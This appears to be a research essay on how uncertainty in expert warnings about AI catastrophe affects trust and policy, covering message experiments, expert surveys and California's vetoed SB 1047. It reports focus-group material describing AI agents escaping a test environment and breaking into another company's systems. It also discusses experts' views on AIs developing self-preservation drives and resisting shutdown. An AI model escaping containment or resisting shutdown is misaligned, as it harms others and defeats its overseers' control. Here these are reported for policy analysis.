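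AI experts also have to admit that some things can't be given a range at all. *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions* (Howe, MacInnis and colleagues, 2019) tested an admission of this sort. According to Stanford News' *Stanford research shows how uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm* (2019), 1,174 American adults read a prediction about sea level over the next hundred years. Some read only that it would rise about four feet. Others also read that it could rise as little as one foot or as much as seven, and the share reporting high trust in scientists was 7.9 percentage points higher in this group. Giving a worst case without a best case had no such effect.

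Half of the participants then read that storm surges could make the damage worse in unpredictable ways. Among them, the share with high trust was 4.9 points lower than among people who had read only the best estimate. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) reports no significant effect from this combination of a range and an admission, so it is safer to conclude that the admission cancelled the benefit of the range than that it left trust lower than the best estimate alone did.

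Many warnings about AI give only the worst case, which didn't help in the experiment. To be honest, an expert who adds a best case must usually also say that AI could fail in ways nobody has thought of, which may undo the gain from adding it.

Averages can also hide opposite reactions. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* cites an analysis of earlier studies in which 25% to 49% of participants saw an estimate given as a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% saw it as a sign of dishonesty or incompetence. Researchers can average these reactions when they measure public trust, but in a closely divided legislature, the smaller group might decide the vote.

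### Contradicting one another

Gustafson and Rice reviewed 68 experiments with almost 39,000 participants and sorted them by the kind of doubt in the message. They report that ranges and probabilities had either positive effects or none, though their table includes a partial exception, a 1995 study in which a range raised trust but lowered the perceived expertise of the source. Statements that more research was needed had mixed effects. Most of the negative effects came from messages in which experts or findings conflicted, and they found no positive effects from these messages.

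They suggest several reasons. People seem to prefer vagueness to conflict. They may also average the opinions they hear, so a dissenter pulls the average away from the warning. And disagreement, unlike a range, is direct evidence against a claim, because it shows that someone who knows the subject rejects it. Some loss of trust is reasonable, since two witnesses who put the risk at 0.1% and 25% can't both be good guides to it.

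Aklin and Urpelainen (2014), in *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy*, measured support for policy, which is more relevant here than trust in a number. They told participants that different shares of experts agreed, such as 60%, 80% or 98%, and found that even modest dissent reduced support. According to Gustafson and Rice, this held only for people who already trusted scientists. Among those who didn't, more agreement lowered support, possibly because near-unanimity looked like collusion. An open letter signed by hundreds of eminent people could similarly lower support from a legislator who already distrusts the signatories.

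Surveys provide weaker evidence for the same conclusion. McCright (2013) found that Americans who thought climate scientists agreed were more likely to support government action. But political orientation also influenced how much agreement people perceived, so politics may explain part of the link by affecting both this perception and support for action.

Recent work gives reasons for caution about the size of these effects. *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, a 2025 paper on scientific disagreements, included a third experiment because the first two had given different results. *The measurement of uncertainty in science communication* (2026) counted 68 measures of uncertainty in 58 studies, which makes it hard to tell whether one study has replicated another. The effects also vary by topic. Gustafson and Rice found in an experiment that disagreement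 did harm when the topic was climate change, but not when it was the labelling of genetically modified food or the hazards of machinery. These results don't show which of those topics AI resembles.

Officials seem to react similarly, since the War College officers were less willing to approve an operation when analysts disagreed. An industry that opposes regulation can therefore benefit from finding a few dissenters, even if it never wins the scientific argument.

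### How far apart AI experts are

Lohn cites a study in which a "concerned" group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 25% and a "sceptical" group put it at 0.1%. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, recruited the 22 participants because they disagreed, so this 250-fold gap overstates the usual spread of opinion. The concerned participants were AI experts, while the sceptics were mainly superforecasters. After long discussions, the groups' median estimates were 20% and 0.12%, still more than 160 times apart.

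Lohn suspects that imprecise terms cause some of the disagreement. The expert with almost total ignorance described earlier would answer "0.1%" if asked how strongly the evidence supports a catastrophe, and "25%" if asked how probable one is. Two people with identical views could in principle produce the entire gap by understanding the question differently. That is unlikely to be the main explanation here, since the groups had plenty of time to discover such a misunderstanding, but a committee faced with two very different numbers should still check for it first.

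Policymakers can also easily mistake an expert's own doubt for a split between camps. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a large 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI more likely than bad ones. Yet 48% of these optimists, or about a third of all respondents, gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. If one of them debated a pessimist before a committee, the members might never learn that both took the danger seriously. Researchers may have changed their minds in the three years since the survey.

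In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with research or professional experience in AI to find out why experts disagree. About two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. They rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that is better than the best human scientists at science, engineering and mathematics.

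| Statement | Share of all who agree | Safety researchers (mean) | Academics (mean) | Industry (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

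How divided these experts look depends on the question. A campaigner could report that 77% want researchers to be concerned, and an opponent could report that 43% think the risks are overstated. The two figures total 120%, so at least a fifth of the respondents agreed with both statements. Those people presumably think the risks are real but others exaggerate them, a view that goes unheard when a hearing has one witness for each side.

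Field found that the answers clustered into two outlooks. Some respondents saw AI as a tool that people can control, and tended to think that the risks are overstated and that a badly behaved system can be switched off. Others saw advanced AI as an agent that may develop a drive to preserve itself. If that is the underlying dispute, it would be useful to ask witnesses what they expect a very capable system to do when someone tries to turn it off, and which test results would change their minds. Their answers would be more useful than more precise probabilities, which won't settle the dispute.

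Respondents who knew less about safety research also tended to worry less. Among people familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI systems as they become more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought we can always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Only 21% of respondents knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as their own survival. Field concludes that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research, not from rejecting it.

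This explanation has only weak support. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the idea that risks are overstated was 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. People already worried about AI have more reason to read about its dangers, so the worry may have come first. Field had respondents read a short text, usually a warning about technology, and their views hardly changed. But only 87 people remained by that stage, divided among four texts, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate effect.

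The sample has other weaknesses. Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, and those interested in safety may have been more likely to respond. About ten respondents were safety researchers, and most of them had taken part in the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey, so a legislature shouldn't treat their average answers as the view of the whole profession.

### The case for and against hedging

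Some campaigners believe experts who warn about AI should stop hedging. They argue that nobody gets urgent political action by stressing uncertainty, and that overconfidence damages experts' credibility only among technical specialists. They say politicians and voters respond to plain warnings, and that anyone who wants the caveats can look them up.

The experiments partly support this. Vague hedges reduce trust, and so does admitting that some of the damage is unpredictable. But giving a range does very little harm, so experts can be clear without claiming to be certain. Most of these studies also measured trust rather than action, and a person can trust an estimate without acting on it.

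The claim that only specialists notice overconfidence is harder to defend. Officials who can't assess a model themselves will ask people who can, so a witness who loses the specialists' trust may soon lose the officials' trust too. One of Field's respondents complained about a text's naive extrapolation from a graph, and would presumably say the same to a civil servant who asked for advice.

The economist Charles Manski argues against false certainty in policy advice, which he calls "incredible certitude", in *Public Policy in an Uncertain World* (2013) and other work. One of his examples comes from the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the budgetary effects of bills for the US Congress. In 2010 the office forecast that a vast reform of American health care would reduce the federal deficit by $138 billion over ten years, and gave no range. Manski objects that a single figure hides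 the assumptions behind it, so legislators can't see how easily the result might change. President Lyndon Johnson supposedly told an economist who offered him a range that "ranges are for cattle", and Manski knows that politicians often ask for single figures.

Manski also describes "duelling certitudes", where analysts state contradictory conclusions and none admits any doubt. This is a particular danger for AI. Suppose one expert thinks the risk is between 1% and 20%, and another thinks it is between 0.1% and 5%. Their ranges overlap, and a committee could see that both consider 3% reasonable. If each drops the hedging and defends an extreme, the committee hears only "20%" and "0.1%". Hiding their doubt leaves the experts in open disagreement, which does more harm in the experiments than admitting doubt.

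Overclaiming also costs credibility when a prediction fails, and a little arithmetic shows how much. Suppose a committee thinks it equally likely that a witness is well informed or an alarmist, and that the events an alarmist warns of happen 10% of the time. The witness gives a 90% chance of a serious AI incident within two years, and none occurs. A well-informed witness would have been that wrong only one time in ten, so the committee should now put the chance that this one is well informed at

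(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 10%

If the witness had said 20%, the figure would have fallen only to 47%. An overconfident witness gains more if the incident happens, but this helps little when the incident is a rare catastrophe.

Overclaiming can be just as damaging for people who say AI is safe. *Public perceptions of biospecimen sampling and uncertainty*, a 2025 paper on personalised nutrition, cites research showing that people are more likely to mistrust denials of uncertainty and claims of absolute safety than admissions of uncertainty. A company that promises its model cannot cause a catastrophe may therefore risk its reputation more than one that publishes its doubts.

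Experts who are unsure how large a risk is can still give firm advice on some policies. In the earlier example, a reporting duty was worth adopting if the risk exceeded 0.1%, a licensing system if it exceeded 1%, and a halt only if it exceeded 20%. An expert who puts the risk between 0.5% and 10% can recommend the reporting duty and advise against the halt without hedging, because the whole range lies above 0.1% and below 20%. The expert needs to hedge only on the licensing system, because its 1% threshold falls inside the range.

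### What false alarms do

The best evidence on failed warnings comes from weather forecasting. A 2009 study by Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that American tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where earlier warnings had more often been false. Where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher. In a 2015 laboratory study by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, participants repeatedly decided whether to salt a town's roads against ice. They became less willing to follow advice that had often been wrong, though the effect was modest. Telling them the probability of freezing improved both their decisions and their willingness to follow the advice. This counts against the campaigners, because it suggests that stating uncertainty can help keep people following warnings after false alarms.

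Tornado warnings are only loosely comparable to warnings about AI. People soon learn whether a tornado warning was right, but a warning about AI may have no date by which it can be judged. A false alarm can also be impossible to distinguish from a disaster that precautions prevented. The computer failures that many experts feared on 1 January 2000 mostly didn't happen, and people still argue about whether the danger was exaggerated or programmers fixed it in time.

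Admitting doubt gives experts only limited protection when a warning later looks like a false alarm, as happened with OpenAI's language model GPT-2. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version for fear of misuse, while saying that it was not sure this was the right decision. Many headlines left out that doubt and described an AI "too dangerous to release". OpenAI published the full model that November, reporting no strong evidence of misuse so far, and sceptics have cited the episode ever since as a case of crying wolf.

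## Which messages about AI risk have moved legislators and voters in tests?

Tests of messages about AI are somewhat more relevant to policy than the trust experiments, because they measured whether people wanted to know more, would take action or would support a particular law. Only one of the randomised tests below involved legislators, and it took place in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT drew wide public attention to AI.

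### Emails to state legislators

In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff tested which emails about AI would get a response from American state legislators. Working with an AI think tank, they emailed more than 7,300 legislative offices an invitation to a webinar on AI policy. Some offices received a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others received neutral facts with a fact sheet. A control group received only background on the think tank and a link to its website. Each kind of email came in two versions, one about economic and technological competition and one about ethics and social effects.

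An office counted as engaged if someone there clicked through to the material, or registered for or attended the webinar. Compared with the control group, engagement was 28% higher with expert information and 34% higher with a story. Schiff and Schiff treat those two results as equal. If 10 in every 100 control offices had engaged, about 13 in every 100 would have engaged with either type of message. The ethical version did as well as the economic one among members of both parties.

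These measures track attention, not support for any law. A click takes a staff member a few seconds, and a legislator might open a fact sheet to find arguments against a bill. The control group's link also led to an organisation's website, which is less useful to a busy office than a page about AI. Some of the rise may therefore reflect how useful the linked page was rather than how persuasive it was.

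Schiff and Schiff write for the London School of Economics that legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged much more than the others. Offices in states that had not yet passed a law on AI were also more likely to respond. Schiff and Schiff point out a dilemma, since the legislatures with the least access to information need it most.

The results apply only partly to catastrophic risk. Williams's arrest had already happened, as had much of the rivalry between the United States and China in another story, but an expert who warns of losing control of AI has no past catastrophe to describe. The experiment still suggests that experts without good statistics can get attention, because a single concrete case drew as much interest as expert information did.

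### What officials thought before anyone briefed them

Researchers surveyed 524 local officials in the United States in 2022 and 504 in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Many felt poorly informed about AI and underprepared to make decisions about it, yet a majority supported government oversight. Their lack of knowledge evidently didn't make most of them want to leave the technology alone. But they were thinking mainly of surveillance, misinformation and political polarisation, and supporting oversight in a survey doesn't commit them to a particular rule.

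State legislators also supported regulation at first, across party lines. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff) combines a survey of 129 legislators in 44 states, from late 2021 and early 2022, with four case studies of AI laws that Idaho, Colorado and Illinois passed between 2019 and 2022. Neither party had yet settled on what the problem with AI was, so legislators could compromise and often deferred to academics and other nonpartisan experts. This uncertainty about the politics of AI, rather than its dangers, seems to have made laws easier to pass.

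The agreement weakened as lobbying became better organised, as AI became tied to issues that already divided the parties, and as proposals moved from mild measures to stricter ones. An expert's warning may therefore have more effect before legislators know their party's position. The evidence is limited. Only about 2% of the 7,355 legislators invited to the survey answered it, and they were probably more interested in AI than the rest. Jacobson and colleagues also studied only laws that had passed, so their cases can't show what kind of dispute stops an AI bill from passing.

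### A campaign group's briefings in Britain

Campaigners have spoken directly about extinction to legislators. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025) describes briefing more than 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025 for ControlAI, a group that campaigns for strict regulation of the most advanced AI. Just over a third were from the House of Commons, about as many were from the House of Lords, and the rest were from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. She estimates that 80–85% were only somewhat familiar with AI.

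One in three of the lawmakers ControlAI briefed publicly backed its campaign, acknowledging concern about an extinction risk from AI and calling for targeted regulation of the most advanced systems. Before the briefings, people had told ControlAI that no lawmaker would support such strong wording.

García Martínez thinks it helped to begin with the experts. If she just asserted that AI could cause extinction, parliamentarians would ask how, and the burden of proof would be on her. So she showed them the one-sentence statement from 2023 and the names of the Nobel laureates and company heads who had signed it. Some replied that the executives were exaggerating to attract investment. She then pointed to scientists with no such interest, and to employees who had been willing to give up valuable shares to speak out. She also brought press articles and a YouGov poll, conducted with ControlAI, in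 which 87% of the British public wanted developers to prove their systems were safe before releasing them.

The talking points she recommends include uncertainty about how AI systems work, but no probability of extinction. She explains that developers train these systems without fully understanding them, and quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that "maybe" people understand 3% of how they work. She then compares AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, which nobody may put into use until engineers or doctors have shown that they are safe.

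This comparison makes uncertainty a reason to regulate. A legislator who hears that experts can't say how likely a disaster is may want to wait for better evidence. If the same legislator hears that AI companies can't predict what their products will do, it seems natural to ask the companies for that evidence. Both statements can be true, but the second puts the burden of proof on the companies. The comparison is open to dispute because engineers know what load a bridge has to bear, and nobody has an equivalent figure for AI.

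García Martínez's report can't show that this argument, or any other, changed anyone's mind, because there was no comparison group. Parliamentarians who give 45 minutes to a campaign group may already be sympathetic, and at first she looked for those with an interest in AI. She also revised the pitch as she went. About two dozen of the 70 people signed, and some of them might have done so after reading a letter instead. ControlAI could have estimated the effect of its briefings by randomizing the order in which it briefed the parliamentarians who agreed to meet, then comparing those already briefed with those still waiting.

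Backing a campaign is also much easier than backing a law. On LessWrong, García Martínez set out ControlAI's proposals, which include a licence for anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and a regulator with the power to prohibit superintelligent AI. Her report doesn't show how many of the supporters would vote for these measures. She noticed that a parliamentarian's background, such as earlier work on regulation, mattered more in the meetings than party did.

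### Fear and hope

Voters' views reach policymakers indirectly, through elections, letters and polls like the one García Martínez carried. For a master's dissertation, a University of Oxford student tested how different emotional appeals affect those views by randomly assigning 1,200 Americans to four groups. One group read nothing about AI risk, and the others read an article that emphasized the dangers, an article that emphasized promising ways to reduce them, or a mixture of the two.

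The frightening article raised people's sense of danger the most. Among its readers, 9% rated the existential risk from AI as extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group. But it got lower credibility ratings than the hopeful article. All three articles increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, though the differences between the three articles were not significant. Support for a six-month pause in AI development was highest among readers of the frightening article.

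Support for the agency was higher among people who thought regulation would work. If that belief causes the support, warnings might not persuade legislators who already accept the danger but doubt that regulation would work. But the student randomly assigned the articles, not the belief, so people who already favoured regulation may have been more inclined to think it works.

The student wrote all three articles, one for each appeal, so they may differ in ways other than emotion. The student calls the work highly imperfect and admits to testing too many things at once. A grant from Lightspeed Grants paid for the participants. All the articles presented a catastrophe as something that could happen, so the experiment can't show whether a more or less certain warning would have gained more support.

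### Extinction compared with jobs and children

Americans found messages about existential risk the least compelling in a test of six AI themes. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 messages about jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In October 2025, they surveyed 1,063 people online, asking each person 15 times to pick the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did very well. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most groups, although people aged 18 to 24 placed it fourth.

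Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should talk about jobs and children. They expect this to create demand for laws that also address the larger risks. The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and the agency Blue State, and wanted to learn how to mobilise the public.

Their method only ranks messages against each other, so a message that comes last may still persuade people. A person who worries about extinction but worries more about losing a job will choose the message about jobs every time. The result is therefore compatible with the dissertation, in which articles about catastrophe increased support for regulation compared with no article. The ranking is useful to a campaigner with time for one message, but much less relevant to a witness whom a committee has asked about catastrophic risk.

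Three messages are also a small sample of a theme. A single message about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health. Without it, the theme would have scored about zero, meaning that people picked the other two messages as best and worst almost equally often. One badly worded message could have lowered the score for existential risk in the same way. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, even though they also concern harm on a very large scale. Perhaps people are put off less by the size of a disaster than by being unable to picture how it would happen.

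The survey also didn't ask what people wanted governments to do. A legislature under pressure over children and chatbots could set an age limit and do nothing about the most capable models. Trippenbach and colleagues' strategy works only if concern about everyday harms leads to support for measures against catastrophic ones, and their test can't establish that it does.

### Executives' warnings and a real incident

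One set of focus groups suggests how a catastrophic risk becomes believable. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious, summarises sessions with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants listened to a script and turned a dial up or down as they agreed or disagreed. Engagious held one round in late July 2026 and another in August.

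The July script used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of how OpenAI's AI agents had escaped a test environment that summer and broken into the systems of the company Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, participants no longer dismissed the future dangers as scaremongering.

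In its summary, Engagious does not give the number of participants or name a sponsor, and it recommends what supporters of AI regulation should say. Between the rounds, it also dropped a claim from the script that AI makes people dumber, added one that AI is dehumanising, and admitted that the risks sound like science fiction. Any of these changes, or differences between the participants, could have contributed to the better reception.

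García Martínez had more success with executives' names, but she showed them to British parliamentarians in private meetings and alongside independent scientists. The messenger may matter less than either account implies. In an online experiment on AI's energy use, Abel Brodeur of the University of Ottawa found that negative messages increased support for regulation, and that it made little difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered them. But energy use is an ordinary harm that people can picture, so they may rely less on the speaker's authority when judging it than when judging the risk of extinction.

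People are partly right to find a real incident more persuasive than a warning. The break-in removed most of the doubt about whether AI agents can get out of a test environment and attack other systems. It provided far less evidence about how likely AI agents are to kill large numbers of people, which experts disagree about most. An audience that moves from "this is a film plot" to "this is happening" may not have considered that question.

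Participants in the July sessions supported six specific measures, including government testing of AI systems and a duty to report incidents, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives were more willing to accept particular measures than "more regulation" in general. Winning support for modest measures may therefore not require persuading people that a catastrophe is plausible.

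### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have published a randomised experiment that varies the uncertainty in a warning about AI catastrophe and measures policymakers' support for regulation. Researchers have instead tested messages that vary in emotion, messenger and kind of harm. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes one such trial, in which the research organisation Social Change Lab measured how willing 3,467 British adults were to act on different AI harms in March 2026.

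The closest evidence on uncertainty is a correlation in a survey of the public. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing and in war. People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than proposals that put innovation first. The preference was stronger among those who thought AI's effects on society were unpredictable. Lundgren and Tallberg randomized the features of the proposals but not people's opinions about AI, so perceived unpredictability may not be the cause. People who find AI unpredictable may also expect it to do more harm. Respondents with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs, the group most like policymakers, preferred safety less strongly than other respondents did.

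A before-and-after survey illustrates why an experiment would need to measure probability and confidence separately. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* surveyed 89 people who attended a Harvard talk in March 2026 by Nate Soares, who argues that superintelligent AI would kill everyone and who co-authored the survey. Their average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and their confidence in that estimate rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale. Agreement that the risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%. People who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident, so it is unclear which change affected their priorities. The audience had chosen to attend, and there was no control group.

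A better experiment would give legislators the same description of a possible catastrophe and vary only what they read about its probability.

| Briefing | What the legislator reads |
|---|---|
| Single estimate | Experts put the chance of this catastrophe within ten years at 3% |
| Range | Their best estimate is 3%, but it could be as low as 1% or as high as 5% |
| Disagreement | Half of the experts say 1% and half say 5% |
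| Unknown probability | Experts think it is possible but can't say how likely it is |

The first three briefings have the same average, so any difference in support among them would come from how the uncertainty is stated. Because the last has no average, researchers would afterwards ask all the legislators for their own estimate of the probability and their confidence in it, to learn what number people supply when they aren't given one.

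Half of each group would also read that another year of research will probably settle the matter, and the other half that it probably won't. That information strongly affected whether officers at the War College wanted to wait. The legislators would then rate a reporting duty, mandatory testing, a licensing system and a halt separately, and say whether they would rather postpone each one for a year. Separate ratings are needed because supporters of mandatory testing and supporters of delay could both answer yes to a single question about "gathering more information".

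Recruiting enough legislators would be the hard part. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two briefings, each briefing needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

legislators. If the difference is half a standard deviation, roughly the effect that numbers had on officers' support for the hostage rescue, n is 63 and the four briefings need about 250 legislators. That is nearly twice as many as answered Jacobson and colleagues' survey. If the difference is only 0.15, the average effect of a range on people's trust in a number, n is about 700. The experiment would then need 2,800 people, more than a third of all the state legislators in the United States.

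Researchers could reduce the number of legislators they need by having each one judge several briefings, as people did in the seven-country survey, and by including legislative staff. They could also test the wording on the public first, which is cheap. Social Change Lab's funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, budgets $13,175 to recruit about 1,600 people for experiments with eight conditions.

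Survey ratings would not show how legislators vote. A group that already briefs legislators could collect more direct evidence by using two honest versions of its briefing. One might give only the median estimate from a forecasting tournament, and the other might add the range of answers. If the group chose the version for each meeting at random, it could later compare how many legislators who received each version sponsored or voted for an AI bill.

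## When has uncertainty been a reason to delay AI regulation?

In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk from frontier AI. Neither the bill's supporters nor its opponents claimed to know exactly how large the risk was or when it would arrive. Opponents saw this uncertainty as a reason to wait for better evidence, while supporters thought it justified requiring companies to test their models.

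### What Senate Bill 1047 required

State senator Scott Wiener's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024) covered AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Its final text concerned "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

Before training a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, build in a way to shut it down, and publish a safety protocol with any sensitive passages removed. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. Independent auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, including any event that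 demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. Each year, a senior officer would also have had to sign a statement for the state's Attorney General assessing the risk that the company's precautions would be insufficient.

Most of these duties were evidence-seeking policy. The strictest rule banned releasing any model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a repeat violation. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a repeat, in addition to any damages.

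### The argument from lack of evidence

Zoe Lofgren, a Californian and the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, wrote to Wiener on 7 August 2024 (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She asked the legislature to set the bill aside for further study because she doubted the evidence about both the danger and the remedy. She saw "little scientific evidence" that advanced models lead to mass casualties or new weapons, but ample evidence of discrimination and misinformation. AI safety science, she wrote, was "still in its infancy", and the standard tests that developers would need in order to comply did not yet exist.

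Her claim about the remedy is the stronger one. The bill mainly concerned models that nobody had built yet, and the harmlessness of weaker models is weak evidence that those would be harmless too. Poor tests, however, would cause trouble as soon as the law took effect. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 models are dangerous, and a test catches half of those but also wrongly flags a tenth of the safe ones. It would flag 108 models, only 10 of them dangerous, and pass the other 10 dangerous ones. That is a serious objection to a ban on release, but a much weaker one to making companies record their tests and show them to others, which is how tests improve.

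Lofgren and seven other Californian Democrats in the House made the argument to Governor Gavin Newsom on 15 August. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) quotes their complaint that the bill was skewed towards "extreme misuse scenarios and hypothetical existential risks". Four days later, after Wiener had accepted substantial amendments, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) told the speaker of the State Assembly that the bill still lacked an "evidentiary basis". They cited disagreement among AI safety researchers about scope and definitions. The War College officers also wanted to wait when analysts disagreed.

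Some of Lofgren's objections had nothing to do with how likely a catastrophe was. She expected developers to stop publishing open models if they were liable for other people's misuse, and she feared that companies would leave California. She and Anna Eshoo also thought the subject belonged to Congress. Trade associations put the economic case first. SIIA's *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024) warned of damage to innovation, the state's economy and national security. A coalition letter from NetChoice (2024) objected that the bill regulated how companies develop models instead of how people misuse them. In Fortune's *Godmother of AI says California's AI bill will harm US ecosystem* (2024), the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li called the bill "overly and arbitrarily restrictive".

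Business groups also made use of Lofgren's doubts. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited her letter to Wiener in its own letter to Newsom.

### The same uncertainty as a reason to act

The *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), written on the same day as Lofgren's, admitted that the "exact nature and timing of these risks remain uncertain". The professors nevertheless considered the risks probable and serious enough to require safety testing. They stressed that the bill required little of companies, which would not need a licence or a government agency's permission to release a model.

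They added that if the risks were science fiction, companies should not object to being held accountable for them. This overstates the case, because a company has to pay for audits and paperwork even if the danger is imaginary. They also predicted that rejecting the bill would look like a mistake within a year, once more capable systems appeared. Several developers added safeguards against biological misuse in 2025, which partly supports the prediction. However, the safeguards reflect continuing doubt about the danger more than proof of it, and the companies added them without this law.

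Bengio (2024), in *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, replied to Li that releasing an open model is irreversible. People were using one such model to generate child sexual abuse images on a large scale, and its developer could no longer withdraw it. If regulators wait to see what people do with a far more capable open model, they will learn of the harm too late to prevent it.

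Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, disputed both of Lofgren's claims. As evidence of danger, he noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both named biological and similar weapons as a potential threat from their models, and that the biologist Kevin Esvelt expected models to be able to create novel pathogens soon. These were warnings and forecasts, not the observed harm Lofgren was asking for. On the remedy, he noted that NIST, the federal standards agency, had already published detailed draft guidance. He wrote that legislators who wait for standards to become "completely clear" will never pass anything. The bill's final text only required developers to "consider" such guidance. Tokson, who supported the bill, described it as a small step in the right direction.

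### Newsom's reasons for the veto

The bill passed both houses with overwhelming majorities, according to Stanford Law School's *Is a "Rogue AI" Catastrophe Coming?*. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies supported it. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his veto message, he agreed with Wiener that California could not "afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and rejected the view that there was no problem to solve (Newsom, 2024).

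His main complaint was that the bill selected models by their size and cost and ignored how people used them, so a large model would face strict rules even for basic tasks. He said smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and the public could get a "false sense of security". He mentioned the harm to innovation more briefly. His objection about evidence was that the bill was not informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis", meaning a study of how AI systems and their capabilities are developing.

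| Objection | Raised by | Kind | What could have answered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little evidence of mass-casualty harm | Lofgren | Evidential | Tests of what models can do |
| Standards and tests not ready | Lofgren and Eshoo | Evidential | Research on testing |
| No analysis of where capabilities are heading | Newsom | Evidential | The analysis |
| Size and cost are poor guides to danger | Newsom | Design | Different criteria |
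| Regulates development instead of misuse | NetChoice | Design | A different kind of law |
| Harm to innovation and the economy | SIIA | Economic | Lighter duties, or data on costs |
| A matter for Congress | Lofgren and Eshoo | Jurisdiction | A federal law |

Only the first three objections are strictly grounds for delay. No amount of evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe would have answered the others, so nobody can say whether better evidence would have saved the bill.

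Newsom's point about small models was a forecast with little evidence, and taken alone it would favour a broader law. But the text of the bill supports part of his complaint. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the computing threshold, while the $100 million minimum training cost would have stayed in the statute and risen only with inflation. If training became cheaper, dangerous models could have fallen outside the law until the legislature amended it.

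Senator Scott Wiener complained that Governor Newsom faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and he called any suggestion that it lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd" (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*). Lofgren welcomed the veto, repeating that rules on AI risk should rest on empirical data and that Congress should make them (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto*, 2024).

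Newsom did seek the evidence he had found missing. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that when he issued the veto, he announced he would work with Li and other researchers on the trajectory analysis. Their findings appeared as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which accepts modelling and historical experience as evidence alongside observed harm. California adopted the lighter Senate Bill 53 a year after the veto.

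### The case for waiting

Five days before the veto, 17 researchers published a general argument for caution about AI laws. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024) argued that "highly committal policy" should meet a "high evidentiary standard", because major laws passed without a clear understanding of the risks may do more harm than good. The signatories included Li, as well as Narayanan, who has criticized p(doom) estimates.

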